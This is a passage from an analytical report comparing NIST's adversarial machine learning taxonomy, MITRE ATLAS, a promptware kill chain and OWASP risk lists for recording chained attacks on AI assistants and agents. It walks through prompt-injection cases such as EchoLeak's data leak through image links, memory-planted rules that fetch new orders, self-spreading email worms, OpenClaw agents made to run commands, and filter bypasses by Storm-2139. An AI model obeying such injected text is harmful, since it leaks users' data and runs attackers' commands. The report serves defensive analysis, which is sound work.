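Vassilev and colleagues list two chained techniques under integrity but don't assign a number to either. In a multi-stage injection, one injected text leads the model to the next. A self-propagating injection contains instructions for a mail assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, so each recipient's assistant may repeat the attack.

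Some real demonstrations match these descriptions but not the category the scheme lists them under. In ZombieAgent, the rule saved in ChatGPT's memory told it to open an email and follow the instructions there, which is a multi-stage injection. But the attack's main purpose was to steal data, so the analyst would want to record it under privacy. For such cases, the NIST text mentions "a blend of integrity and privacy attacks", in which the attacker makes a model obtain information and then leak it. But the diagram of the scheme shows the goals as separate circles.

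The NIST taxonomy has a two-paragraph section on agents. Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents inherit the weaknesses of generative models, and that their tools increase the risk because an attacker may be able to run code or take data from the surrounding system. They say security research on agents is still in its early stages. They mention that an agent may have memory, but the index has no entry for planting something in that memory, or for a hostile message that passes from one agent to another.

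Several combinations of methods appear elsewhere in the text, usually in a sentence or two:

- An attacker copies a model to prepare other attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", because knowledge of the parameters allows white-box methods.
- An attacker poisons the training data to make property inference easier. Property inference means learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as how much of it concerns one group of people.
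- An attacker gets a language model to generate many passages, then uses membership inference to work out which ones came from the training data.
- An attacker buys expired web domains that a public training dataset still links to, and replaces the content with poisoned examples.
- An attacker uses Rowhammer, the memory fault from the guardrail experiment, to extract parts of an image-recognition model.

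The index contains most of the methods in this list but none of the connections between them, so someone who works from its numbers instead of the full text won't learn that attackers can use extraction to prepare for evasion.

### Same numbers, different attacks

The main criticism of the NIST taxonomy is that it classifies attacks one at a time. An analyst can attach several of its numbers to an incident, but cannot use them to record the order of the attacks or how one depends on another.

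The taxonomy classifies both EchoLeak and the mail assistant that forwards messages to an attacker as .015 and .039 under privacy. The two attacks need different repairs, and a defender could not tell from those numbers alone which one to make. A stricter list of permitted addresses would stop the EchoLeak image from carrying data out, but it would not stop the assistant from forwarding mail. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail would stop the forwarding but not EchoLeak, in which Copilot leaked data without sending any mail.

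The numbers also don't show whether one attack depended on another. The researchers who attacked Proofpoint's filter first copied a model (.031) and then used the copy to prepare evasive emails (.022). Another attacker might steal a model to avoid paying for it and separately fool it with a lucky guess. Both cases get the same numbers. Limiting the information the filter revealed would have made the Proofpoint evasion harder but would not have affected the second attacker's guess.

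Part of the problem is the structure of the diagrams. Vassilev and colleagues connect each attack class to the goal it serves and the capabilities it requires, and some classes, such as backdoor attacks, require more than one capability. But the diagrams do not show what a successful attack allows the attacker to do next. After E3, the EchoLeak attacker could influence Copilot's answer, and that influence made E4 possible. The taxonomy classifies influence over a model's answer as an integrity violation, not as a capability for another attack.

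Vassilev and colleagues based the NIST taxonomy on a review of research on adversarial machine learning, and they describe its terms as "a starting point" and not as exhaustive. Most of that research studied attacks separately, so a faithful summary would also treat them separately. They acknowledge that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure, and that defenders should consider software, networks and storage along with the model. They also write that securing AI will require methods from both machine learning and conventional cybersecurity. It is still unclear how to combine these methods and whether together they would miss anything important.

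This is a fair answer to the complaint that the taxonomy is incomplete, but a less convincing defence of the index. The NIST report plainly recognises that attacks combine, yet its index, the part best suited to automatic use, leaves the combinations out. Vassilev told the 2025 conference that the index allows precise references to individual attacks and would help companies build products that check compliance. Such a product could confirm that a mail assistant has some protection against .015 and some against .039, but the numbers wouldn't show whether an attacker who got past one protection would also have got past the other.

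### What NIST has published since

NIST is revising the taxonomy. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft with the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102e2026, and invited comments until 18 December. The draft, like NIST's other recent documents, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the new term.

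The draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and adds a separate index for them. This could matter a great deal for cross-system attacks, since an agent's tools connect it to other systems. According to the announcement, the draft keeps the same basic arrangement by machine-learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. New entries could give numbers to steps that now lack them, but a longer list would not by itself show which step made another possible. NIST may change the draft after the comments, so the March 2025 edition is still the one to cite.

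Most of NIST's other work since then concerns defences. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a set of security controls adapted to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project page offered a draft outline only for predictive AI. The overlays draw on both the 2025 taxonomy and NIST's general catalogue of security controls, so they combine AI and conventional security defences, but they don't change how attacks are classified. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its general cybersecurity framework to AI, likewise list the taxonomy as a separate resource.

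NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has come closer to treating the connection between systems as a subject of its own. In January 2026 it asked for information on the risks "that arise when combining AI model outputs with the functionality of software systems" (NIST, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*). It named three sources of risk: hostile data that a model reads, models that someone has already tampered with, and models that cause harm without any attacker. EchoLeak belongs with the first. The request left out risks that agents share with other software, such as faulty authentication. It is hard to say whether E5 falls among these shared risks, because the address list was an ordinary weakness that became useful to the attacker only through the model's output.

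CAISI had also tested "agent hijacking", which FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* describes as an attack in which an agent takes in data containing malicious instructions. In the 2025 taxonomy, this attack is indirect prompt injection. CAISI concluded that evaluators need to keep updating their tests to anticipate new weaknesses.

Another NIST centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on managing agents, including their identity and authorization. This is the part of the problem Hardy identified, since his compiler could not tell whose authority it was using. David Soto, the security chief at Trellix, said in IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems* that the government's efforts were "barely starting". That is a fair description of the work on agents, since the published overlay work was still only a proposal in October.

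### Whether an injected agent counts as out of control

NIST's newest classification divides incidents by who gave the instruction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent breaks its operator's controls by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed. EchoLeak would therefore not be a control incident, although Copilot did something its operator had tried to prevent.

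The distinction makes sense because an operator would respond differently to a hostile email than to an agent that exceeds its task without outside influence. But an investigator can apply it only after tracing the action back to its source. If the logs had not kept the text that Copilot retrieved, EchoLeak could have looked like a case of Copilot leaking data without outside influence. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them, where an outsider's email is a more likely cause.

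More than 400 people discussed related problems at a NIST workshop in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants considered how to trace activity through a series of agents and how to use consistent terms for incidents. They also warned that isolating one computer may not contain a compromised agent, because the agent can still act through connected services. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to update its general incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. An attack that begins with an injection and ends with an agent going further than the attacker asked would need both parts.

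## Can MITRE ATLAS record a chain from first access to final harm?

ATLAS stores each documented attack as an ordered series of steps, which the numbers in the NIST index can't represent. It comes closer than the other schemes in this report to recording a whole attack, though its records often leave out why one step made the next possible.

### How ATLAS records an attack

One ATLAS case study describes a fraud against a tax system. The attackers bought people's identity details and sharp face photos on an online black market, then used the details to register accounts. They also bought modified phones, a virtual camera app and software that turns a still photo into a video with blinking eyes. The tax system's face recognition accepted the videos, and the attackers sent invoices to supposed clients. In the July 2026 release of the ATLAS data, MITRE (2026) divides this case into eight steps,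 each with a technique and a tactic. The tactics range from Reconnaissance for buying the photos to Impact for sending the invoices.

ATLAS records a tactic for each step, so it can classify the same technique under different aims. Fooling a model (T0015) counts as Initial Access in the tax case, where it let the attackers in. It counts as Defense Evasion in a case where researchers disguised malicious network traffic, and as Impact in the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. NIST's index has one number for evasion, regardless of the attacker's aim.

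In ATLAS, only an attack's case study shows the order in which its steps happened. Most people see ATLAS as a matrix, with a column for each tactic. MITRE numbers the columns from 1 (Reconnaissance) to 16 (Impact), but real attacks don't follow that order. The Proofpoint exercise began in column 10, went back to column 4 and then jumped to 13 and 16.

ATLAS also gives every technique one of three maturity labels, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence available. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a security team's exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by attackers in a real incident. The labels apply to single techniques, so a chain could consist entirely of realized techniques even if nobody had ever combined them.

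MITRE labels whole attacks differently, as "incidents" or "exercises", depending mainly on who carried them out. One incident is malware containing a prompt injection that failed on every model the researchers tried. In another, someone added instructions to Amazon's coding extension for wiping users' files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped them from running. A poisoned add-on that 16 people downloaded and ran within eight hours is an exercise, because a security researcher had published it as a harmless warning.

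### Where ATLAS meets ATT&CK

ATLAS took most of its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional intrusions. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The July 2026 release also has 16 tactics, 14 of which have an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a copy of the model.

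The number of techniques has grown much faster. It rose from 30 at launch to 66 in the September 2025 release. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 for November 2025, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives roughly 101 for May 2026, or about 170 with sub-techniques. ATT&CK is still much larger, with 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone.

The borrowed tactics don't always fit attacks on AI systems. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, but it also lists prompt injection under that tactic, including the one used in EchoLeak. In that attack, the model followed instructions written in plain sentences, and none of the attacker's code ran.

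Lateral Movement is the ATLAS tactic for moving from one system to another. It was missing from the September 2025 release, and MITRE added it at the end of October, noting that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than an ordinary user account. But MITRE does not always use this tactic when an attack passes from an AI component to a linked system. In one demonstration, text in a calendar invitation made Google's Gemini assistant control the windows and boiler in the victim's home, and MITRE classified that step as Privilege Escalation. In another, an agent read a file containing a secret key, and MITRE classified that step as Execution. MITRE does use Lateral Movement in its record of an attack on Lenovo's support chatbot, where it covers the use of a session cookie stolen from a human support agent. A search for Lateral Movement alone would therefore miss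 the step in which Gemini controlled devices in the victim's home.

The boundary between the two catalogues is also changing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April explains that ATT&CK split Defense Evasion that month into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment. In July, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic linked to the old ATT&CK entry, so an analyst who uses both catalogues has to decide which of the two new tactics applies. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK now includes AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. ATLAS also has cases in which AI was only the attacker's tool, such as malware that queries a language model for commands to run on an infected computer. An analyst could reasonably look for such an attack in either catalogue.

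### Techniques for agents

Several of the agent techniques fill gaps in NIST's 2025 index. The September 2025 release, which MITRE prepared with the security company Zenity, added poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, stealing credentials from that configuration and sending data out through its tools. Zenity describes five more from the first update of 2026:

- using an AI service's programming interface as part of an attack, for example to send commands to malware
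- collecting credentials through an agent's tools
- planting false or hostile data where an agent's tools will find it
- destroying data through an agent's tools
- "AI agent clickbait", which lures an agent that browses the web into clicking or copying something harmful

In ATLAS, an analyst can record the deletion of database rows, which has no number in NIST's index, as data destruction through a tool. Zenity sells security for agents and so benefits from attention to these threats, but demonstrations support at least some of the entries. In one, a web page asked visitors whether they were a computer and offered instructions to confirm it. Anthropic's Claude, which was controlling a computer through its screen, clicked a button that copied a command to the clipboard. It then opened a terminal and pasted the command in.

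The Secure AI project, which MITRE runs with banks, technology companies and other firms, completed a phase of its work with the April 2026 updates. Besides the new techniques, Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new case studies, more than ten new defences and the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, an interactive tool for exploring and querying the catalogue. They said in May that the graph would also supply information to a planned ATLAS AI agent, and MITRE now lists such an agent among its public software projects.

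An attack graph shows what an attacker could do next in a particular system. A knowledge graph instead connects the entries in a catalogue, which can help a defender see what two attacks have in common. In the Lenovo case, researchers made the chatbot write a web image whose address would carry the support agent's session cookie to their server. EchoLeak also leaked data through an image's address, and MITRE assigns both steps the same technique, T0077. A company that prevented its chat pages from loading such images could block this step in both attacks.

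### EchoLeak under ATLAS

MITRE added EchoLeak on 30 June 2026, just over a year after Microsoft published its advisory. The record has twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11. The table shows this report's interpretation of how they match E1 to E5.

| EchoLeak step | MITRE's steps | Technique and tactic |
|---|---|---|
| E1: a hostile email passes the injection filter | 0: write the prompt | T0065, Resource Development |
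| | 3: send the email | T0093, Initial Access |
| | 4: phrase it as business text | T0068, Defense Evasion |
| E2: the assistant retrieves it | 1: add content that Copilot is likely to retrieve | T0066, Resource Development |
| | 5: the email enters the index | T0070, Persistence |
| | 6: the employee uses Copilot, which retrieves the email | T0051.002, Execution |
| E3: the model obeys and selects private data | 7: Copilot collects the data | T0085.000, Collection |
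| E4: its output carries the data in a link | 8: the answer uses a form of link the filter misses | T0067, Defense Evasion |
| | 9: the page tries to load an image with the data in its address | T0077, Exfiltration |
| E5: a permitted service fetches the link | 10: a Teams service fetches the address | T0025, Exfiltration |
| Outside the five steps | 2: set up a server to receive the data | T0079, Resource Development |
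| | 11: harm to the company or its users | T0048, Impact |

ATLAS records EchoLeak much more fully than the NIST index allows. It can record all five steps, including the link and the fetch, which have no NIST number of their own. Step 6 also includes the employee's use of Copilot, which the five-step outline leaves out. ATLAS also separates EchoLeak from the mail assistant that forwards messages to an attacker, although both get the same NIST numbers. Forwarding mail would be exfiltration through an agent's tool (T0086), while EchoLeak used the image and the Teams service.

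MITRE's record of EchoLeak is weakest where a protection failed. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a chain of bypasses, starting with Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts. MITRE's record has no step in which the email passes that classifier. MITRE mentions the classifier in step 0 as something the attackers planned for, but in step 4 it explains the harmless wording as a way to avoid the user's suspicion, which is strange because the attack didn't require the user to open the email.

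The description of E3 is also doubtful. MITRE says the instructions made Copilot search the data the employee could access, but the discoverers say the model could pass on only what was already in its input. The difference affects a company's estimate of what it could have lost, and the discoverers' version is the safer one to follow.

E5 is the step that most needs ATT&CK. The technique MITRE chose for it, T0025, also covers researchers extracting model files from the Google Photos app and a website learning a visitor's internet address. One of its listed defences reads "Access controls can prevent exfiltration", which would not lead an engineer to the list of permitted addresses that needed correcting. An analyst could add a technique from ATT&CK's Exfiltration tactic, but none of the twelve steps in MITRE's record uses one. The added technique would describe what the attacker did, and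 the mistake in the address list would still appear only in the description. E4 also depends partly on ordinary web behaviour, but T0077 describes it well enough.

### What the link between steps means

Each step in the data has a "leads-to" field that names the next step, so software can follow a chain without interpreting the descriptions. In some cases, but not all, the link means that one step made the next possible.

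In the Proofpoint case, later steps depend on earlier ones, because the researchers needed the scores to train their copy of the model and needed the copy to prepare their emails. In the EchoLeak record, setting up the attacker's server (step 2) leads to sending the email (step 3), but the attacker could have sent the email without a server and didn't need one until step 10. A defender who relied on these links would expect the loss of the server to stop the email, but it would only stop the data from arriving.

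The links can also join events that never followed one another. Researchers showed that the same calendar invitation to Gemini could have several results, including offensive answers, deleted appointments, open windows and a video call streamed to the attacker. MITRE's record connects these in a single sequence, so the offensive answer leads to the deleted appointments and the open windows lead to a web page. The format doesn't require this, because "leads-to" holds a list and can name several next steps. The ZombieAgent record, added on the same day, has one path that ends with data theft and a separate one that continues with collecting the addresses of new victims.

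Some of the recorded steps did not happen. The last step of EchoLeak describes the harm that "could" follow if someone used the attack against a real company. A case about the face-recognition company Clearview AI begins with a researcher who got into its private code repository. It then lists training data that attackers "could have downloaded" and future releases they could have damaged. A human reader can tell from the wording that these steps are hypothetical, but the data has no field to mark them as such. A program that counted these links would give a possible harm the same weight as an observed one.

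The data also doesn't record where each step took place. EchoLeak has one target, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the Teams service appears only in the text of step 10, so a search can't find the trust boundaries that the attack crossed. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a security document for the agent OpenClaw, supplements ATLAS with diagrams of how data moves between the parts of the system. It covers the agent, the gateway that handles logins and messages, the connected chat apps and the add-on marketplace, and includes an invitation for readers to propose attack chains. Combining ATLAS with these diagrams is sensible because they can show which part an attacker reaches next.

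### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw, which the Cline attacker installed on other people's computers, has also been a target. It runs on the user's own machine, takes requests through ordinary chat apps and can act without asking each time. In February 2026, MITRE investigated a group of attacks on it. The team mapped the attacks to ATLAS and diagrammed their flow to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*).

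Adversa AI's *OpenClaw attacks* counts four cases and seven new techniques in the investigation. The ATLAS data has four OpenClaw cases from that month.

| Case | How the attacker got in | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control pages | Hundreds of control pages were open to the internet, some without a login. A proxy misconfiguration let the researcher bypass the login. | Read passwords and keys for connected services, and have the agent run commands |
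| Poisoned skill | An add-on in a public registry contained a prompt injection. | Make the agent run a command that contacted the researcher's server |
| One-click takeover | The victim clicked a link, and a script in the browser stole a login token. | Switch off the agent's requests for confirmation, escape its container and run commands on the computer |
| Remote control | A web page contained a prompt injection. | Have the agent run a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts |

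Adversa AI calls the four cases "confirmed attack cases", and MITRE's page for the investigation refers to "critical incidents". The ATLAS data labels all four as exercises, which fits the descriptions better because a researcher or security company carried out each one. The exposed control pages and the 16 downloads of the poisoned skill show that real users were vulnerable, but neither shows that a criminal exploited them.

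In the investigation report, MITRE (2026) names the common techniques as direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking an agent's tools and modifying its configuration. The report proposes using the most frequent techniques to decide which weaknesses are most likely to matter. But with four demonstrations, two by the same researcher, frequency may mostly reflect what those researchers chose to test.

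A common technique is also not necessarily a chokepoint, since an attacker may have another way to reach the same result. In the case summaries, prompt injection was essential to the poisoned skill and the remote control, but the one-click takeover used a stolen token and a flaw in OpenClaw's software, so even a perfect defence against injection would not have stopped it. In the first case, the researcher got past the login before sending the agent any instructions. Changing the agent's settings was important in the last two cases but doesn't appear in the summaries of the others.

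Running commands on the machine is the best candidate, because it appears in all four summaries. A user who stopped OpenClaw from running commands, or confined it to a computer with nothing valuable on it, would have prevented the worst results in every case, although the exposed control pages would still have revealed the stored passwords and keys. MITRE's list partly reflects this by including tool invocation, but that category is broad enough to cover a calendar lookup as well as a shell command. The attack flows are more useful here than the frequencies, because they show which steps each attack needed.

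### Which attacks get a record

ATLAS depends on documented attacks, and most of its recent cases come from researchers. Of the 26 newest cases in the July 2026 release (numbers 42 to 67), 19 are exercises and seven are incidents. None of the seven incidents is a prompt injection known to have damaged a linked system. The most common chains in ATLAS are therefore poor evidence of what criminals do.

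Two of the recorded incidents were cross-system or multi-vector attacks with real consequences. In one, somebody published an npm package under the name of the email service Postmark. The package provided a working MCP server and reached more than 1,000 downloads a week before a new version added the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of every email sent through it. The attack entered through a software registry and compromised users' email without any model having to follow a hostile instruction.

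In the other case, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials and used them to enter accounts on Microsoft's AI service. The group then got around the safety filters and let other people generate prohibited images, including intimate images of celebrities. MITRE's record includes the relay server that gave others access, the jailbreaks and the harm from the images. ATLAS can therefore record ordinary intrusion methods and attacks on a model in the same chain when someone writes the case that way.

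The July 2026 release has no case for Cline, although that attack reached real users. The closest record describes Microsoft's test of an agent that Anthropic provides for GitHub. The test used text from an outsider, worded as a compliance review, to get the agent to read a secret key and print it without its first few characters. GitHub's scanner did not recognise the shortened key, and the researchers could put the missing characters back. Anthropic fixed the flaw within a week of the report. The record ends with the leaked key and the ways of sending it out, so it has no equivalent of the altered cache or the package published under Cline's name.

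## What do kill chains and risk lists add?

ATLAS records each attack as its own sequence of steps, so two records may have little in common. A kill chain fixes the stages in advance, so an analyst can judge how far an attack got. Lockheed Martin's version fits prompt injection badly because in its middle stages the attacker builds a malicious file and installs it on a computer. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for attacks that start with a prompt. It calls the hostile input promptware, meaning text, images or audio that work like malware by making an application's model misuse the application's data and permissions.

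### Seven stages

The table shows how many of the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues scored include each stage. The last column applies their definitions to the five steps of EchoLeak.

| Stage | What the attacker achieves | Attacks (of 36) | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile instructions enter the model's input | 36 | E1 and E2 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions forbid | 33 | E3, doubtfully |
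| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model reveal what it can reach | 1 | Empty |
| Persistence | The instructions survive beyond one use of the model | 17 | The email waits in the mailbox |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new orders | 2 | Empty |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 | Empty |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the final result, such as stolen data | 36 | The theft in E3, then E4 and E5 |

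Brodt and colleagues use "privilege" to mean a model's willingness to do things it can do but has learned to refuse, not access to an administrator account. A successful jailbreak therefore counts as a gain in privilege. An attacker who asks only for things the model would do anyway can skip this stage.

In a promptware attack, reconnaissance comes after access because the injected prompt carries it out. In a conventional intrusion, attackers study the target first to find a way in. Promptware can instead have the model list the files, tools and stored data around it, then use the results to choose the next step. This helps an attacker who plants a prompt on a web page without knowing which assistant will read it. Reconnaissance is optional because most attackers know their target and write the whole plan into the prompt.

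Persistence is weaker when the instructions are in an email or calendar entry, because they take effect only when the application retrieves them, and stronger when they are in an assistant's long-term memory, which is present in every conversation. Command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches text from the internet. In ZombAI, a demonstration from October 2024, a web page made ChatGPT save a rule to its memory. At the start of each conversation, ChatGPT had to add one to a counter, open the GitHub issue with that number and follow the instructions there. The attacker could give ChatGPT new instructions by writing another issue.

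Lateral movement covers an attack's spread to other systems, which does more harm to one victim, and its spread to other users, which creates more victims. An attack can reach other systems when one agent triggers another inside the same application, or when an assistant uses its permissions on a phone to open a different app. It can reach other users when an email assistant copies the hostile instructions into outgoing mail, where the recipients' assistants read them. Brodt and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's tools to counter spread between systems, and checking whether outgoing text repeats incoming text to counter spread between users.

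### Do newer attacks reach more stages?

Brodt and colleagues report that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. Their 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Attacks | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The abstract says at least 21 attacks reached four stages, and the table contains 22. None reached more than five.

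The average number of stages per attack rose from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024 and 3.95 in the last period, but most of that rise depends on the 2023 average, which covers just three attacks. The share of attacks with at least four stages grew from 7 of 12 in 2024 to 15 of 21 in the last period, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. The first five-stage attack dates from March 2024, and no later attack has had more stages.

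Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent ones, so the trend reflects published research better than crime. Ben Nassi, one of those colleagues, also helped create three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the only one with reconnaissance. Researchers know their own attacks in detail and may find more stages in them, though this doesn't make the scores wrong. Assistants also gained memories, tools and connections during these years, so later attackers could use more stages.

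An attack with more stages isn't necessarily worse. In August 2025, a researcher used a website to make the coding agent Devin run malware that gave him remote control. That attack counts as three stages, while one that only leaked messages from private Slack channels counts as four.

### EchoLeak on the promptware chain

The initial access stage fits EchoLeak well. It includes whatever gets the prompt past input filters and ends when the text reaches the model, so it covers both E1 and E2. The email's wait in the mailbox counts as persistence, but it happened between those two steps, while the kill chain puts persistence fourth.

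Privilege escalation is the weakest match. Brodt and colleagues fill that cell with "Auto RAG mix", meaning that Copilot automatically combined outside mail with internal documents. Copilot was designed to do that, and did so during retrieval (E2). The better candidate is E3, in which the attacker used the email to ask for the most sensitive information in the model's input. That required a jailbreak only if Microsoft had trained or instructed Copilot to refuse such requests.

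The rest of the attack falls under actions on objective, including the link that Copilot's filter missed and the Teams service that fetched it. The chain therefore gives the least detail about the part of EchoLeak that was probably easiest to fix. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, has the same four stages. It sent data out through an expired web domain that was still on a list of permitted addresses and was available to anyone for $5. The two attacks look alike on the chain, even though Salesforce had to stop trusting a domain and Microsoft had to stop trusting a service that fetched other addresses.

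Of the three empty stages, only command and control was clearly absent, because the attacker had no way to change the email's instructions once Copilot was following them. The researchers did a lot of reconnaissance in the ordinary sense, but they did it before gaining access, and the promptware chain has no stage for reconnaissance before access.

EchoLeak has no entry under lateral movement, even though it is a cross-system attack, because Brodt and colleagues require the compromise to spread and only data passed through Teams. Yet they do count lateral movement in the calendar-invitation attack on Google's assistant, which opened a Zoom link and streamed the victim's video. That attack didn't compromise Zoom either, so the distinction between the two cases is slight.

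Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy." The places where EchoLeak doesn't fit the stages are acceptable on those terms, but they are more of a problem for the trend, which depends on counting the stages.

### Loops, branches and ordinary software

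Morris II, the five-stage attack of March 2024, is a worm that steals data and spreads through messages sent by email assistants. The attack starts again at initial access for each recipient. Brodt and colleagues say this kind of spread lets one injection compromise many systems. However, the worm's row in their table has only one entry for lateral movement and doesn't show the return to the first stage or the separate theft from each victim. ZombAI also loops, alternating between fetching orders and carrying them out, and each new order may have a different objective.

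Attacks with more than one version are hard to score. The table gives ZombieAgent, the attack that planted rules in ChatGPT's memory, five stages, including persistence and lateral movement by "self-replication". But Radware showed the spread in a separate version, in which the attacker's server sent the emails. The table leaves command and control blank, although one of the stored rules told ChatGPT to open an email from the attacker and follow its instructions. An attacker who could replace that email could change the instructions, much as in ZombAI. Removing lateral movement would lower the count to four, and adding command and control to the original five would raise it to six, the highest in the table.

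When an attack moves from a prompt into ordinary software, the promptware kill chain stops early. In the Devin case, the cells for remote control and a lasting foothold are blank because conventional malware, rather than prompts, provided both. Brodt and colleagues note that running an attacker's code may start a new kill chain "unrelated to promptware's kill chain". At Cline, the issue title would count as initial access and the attacker's program as the action on objective. The altered cache, the stolen credential and the published package would belong to the second chain. That chain is hard to call unrelated, because on the most likely account it could start only because the first one had worked.

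Attacks that begin in ordinary software fit the promptware kill chain less well, because the definition of promptware excludes conventional exploits such as memory corruption, even when the result is similar. In *Cascade*, the attacker crashed one component and corrupted the guardrail's copy of the prompt before the jailbreak could work, and only the jailbreak belongs on the chain. The false Postmark package, which copied users' emails to an attacker, falls entirely outside the chain because no model had to follow a hostile prompt.

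The kill chain works better for examining an application than for scoring attacks. A developer can use it to check which stages an application makes possible. An assistant with no memory and no way to contact other systems allows fewer of them. When Brodt and colleagues sorted published defences by stage, they found three kinds against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

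### The two OWASP lists

OWASP's top-ten lists for agentic applications and for LLM applications both carry the year 2026. The agentic list came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?* OWASP (2026) dates the new LLM list 3 August 2026. LLM01:2026 is the LLM list's code for prompt injection.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) distinguishes the LLM list, which covers a model used as a component of an application, from the agentic list, which covers a model that acts by calling tools, keeping memories and triggering events in other systems. The agentic list's entries run from ASI01 to ASI10. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* gives goal hijacking and rogue agents as examples of risks with no equivalent in a single exchange with a chatbot.

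The next table lists the LLM entries with their previous ranks and the steps of EchoLeak that fit them.

| 2026 entry | Rank in 2025 | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | 1 | E1 and E3 |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | The result of E3 to E5 |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | 6 | Arguably E3 |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | 3 | |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | 10 | |
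| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Arguably E3 |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | E2 |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | 5 | E4 and part of E5 |

Several of these entries concern linked systems. Excessive agency means an application gives its model more tools, permissions or independence than the task needs, such as the ability to delete database rows. Vector and embedding weaknesses cover the document stores used for retrieval. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* notes that an attacker needs write access only to content the retriever collects, not to the application. Improper output handling concerns whatever receives the model's output, such as a browser or a terminal. Supply chain covers third-party components. The closest equivalents on the agentic list are memory and context poisoning, and tool misuse.

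### One chain, four entries

EchoLeak clearly fits four entries in the LLM list. Excessive agency is arguable because Copilot had access to a lot of data but didn't need any power to change things. Hidden context exposure is also arguable. It covers material in the model's input that the user can't see, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy text, and EchoLeak could leak some of that along with the documents.

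The 2026 wording of LLM10 describes E4 more directly than anything in NIST's index. Invicti reports that the entry now covers programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, which lets an attacker use the fetch to send data out. The Copilot page did this when it loaded the image. The entry doesn't describe the mistake in the list of permitted addresses, but a developer who followed it would at least look at the right part of the system.

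The Cline attack divides differently. The issue title counts as prompt injection, the shell access as excessive agency, and the altered package as a supply-chain risk. Goal hijacking and tool misuse from the agentic list also apply because the triage agent chose its own actions. The shared cache and the wrongly deleted token have no obvious entry among these, since both were problems of ordinary software management.

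Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the OWASP list as a tool for setting priorities, and none of this is a fault in such a list. Overlapping entries may even help, because someone who reads only about disclosure can still learn about part of the problem. The number of entries an attack matches mainly reflects how OWASP divided the subject, so it doesn't measure severity.

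The ranking is harder to reconcile with chained attacks, because a low-ranked risk can be the easiest place to stop an attack that begins with the highest-ranked one. Output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list, and a team with time for only the first few entries would leave it for later. If Reddy and Gujral are right that a stricter address list would have stopped EchoLeak's automatic leak, a team following the ranking would have left the fix that broke the chain until last.

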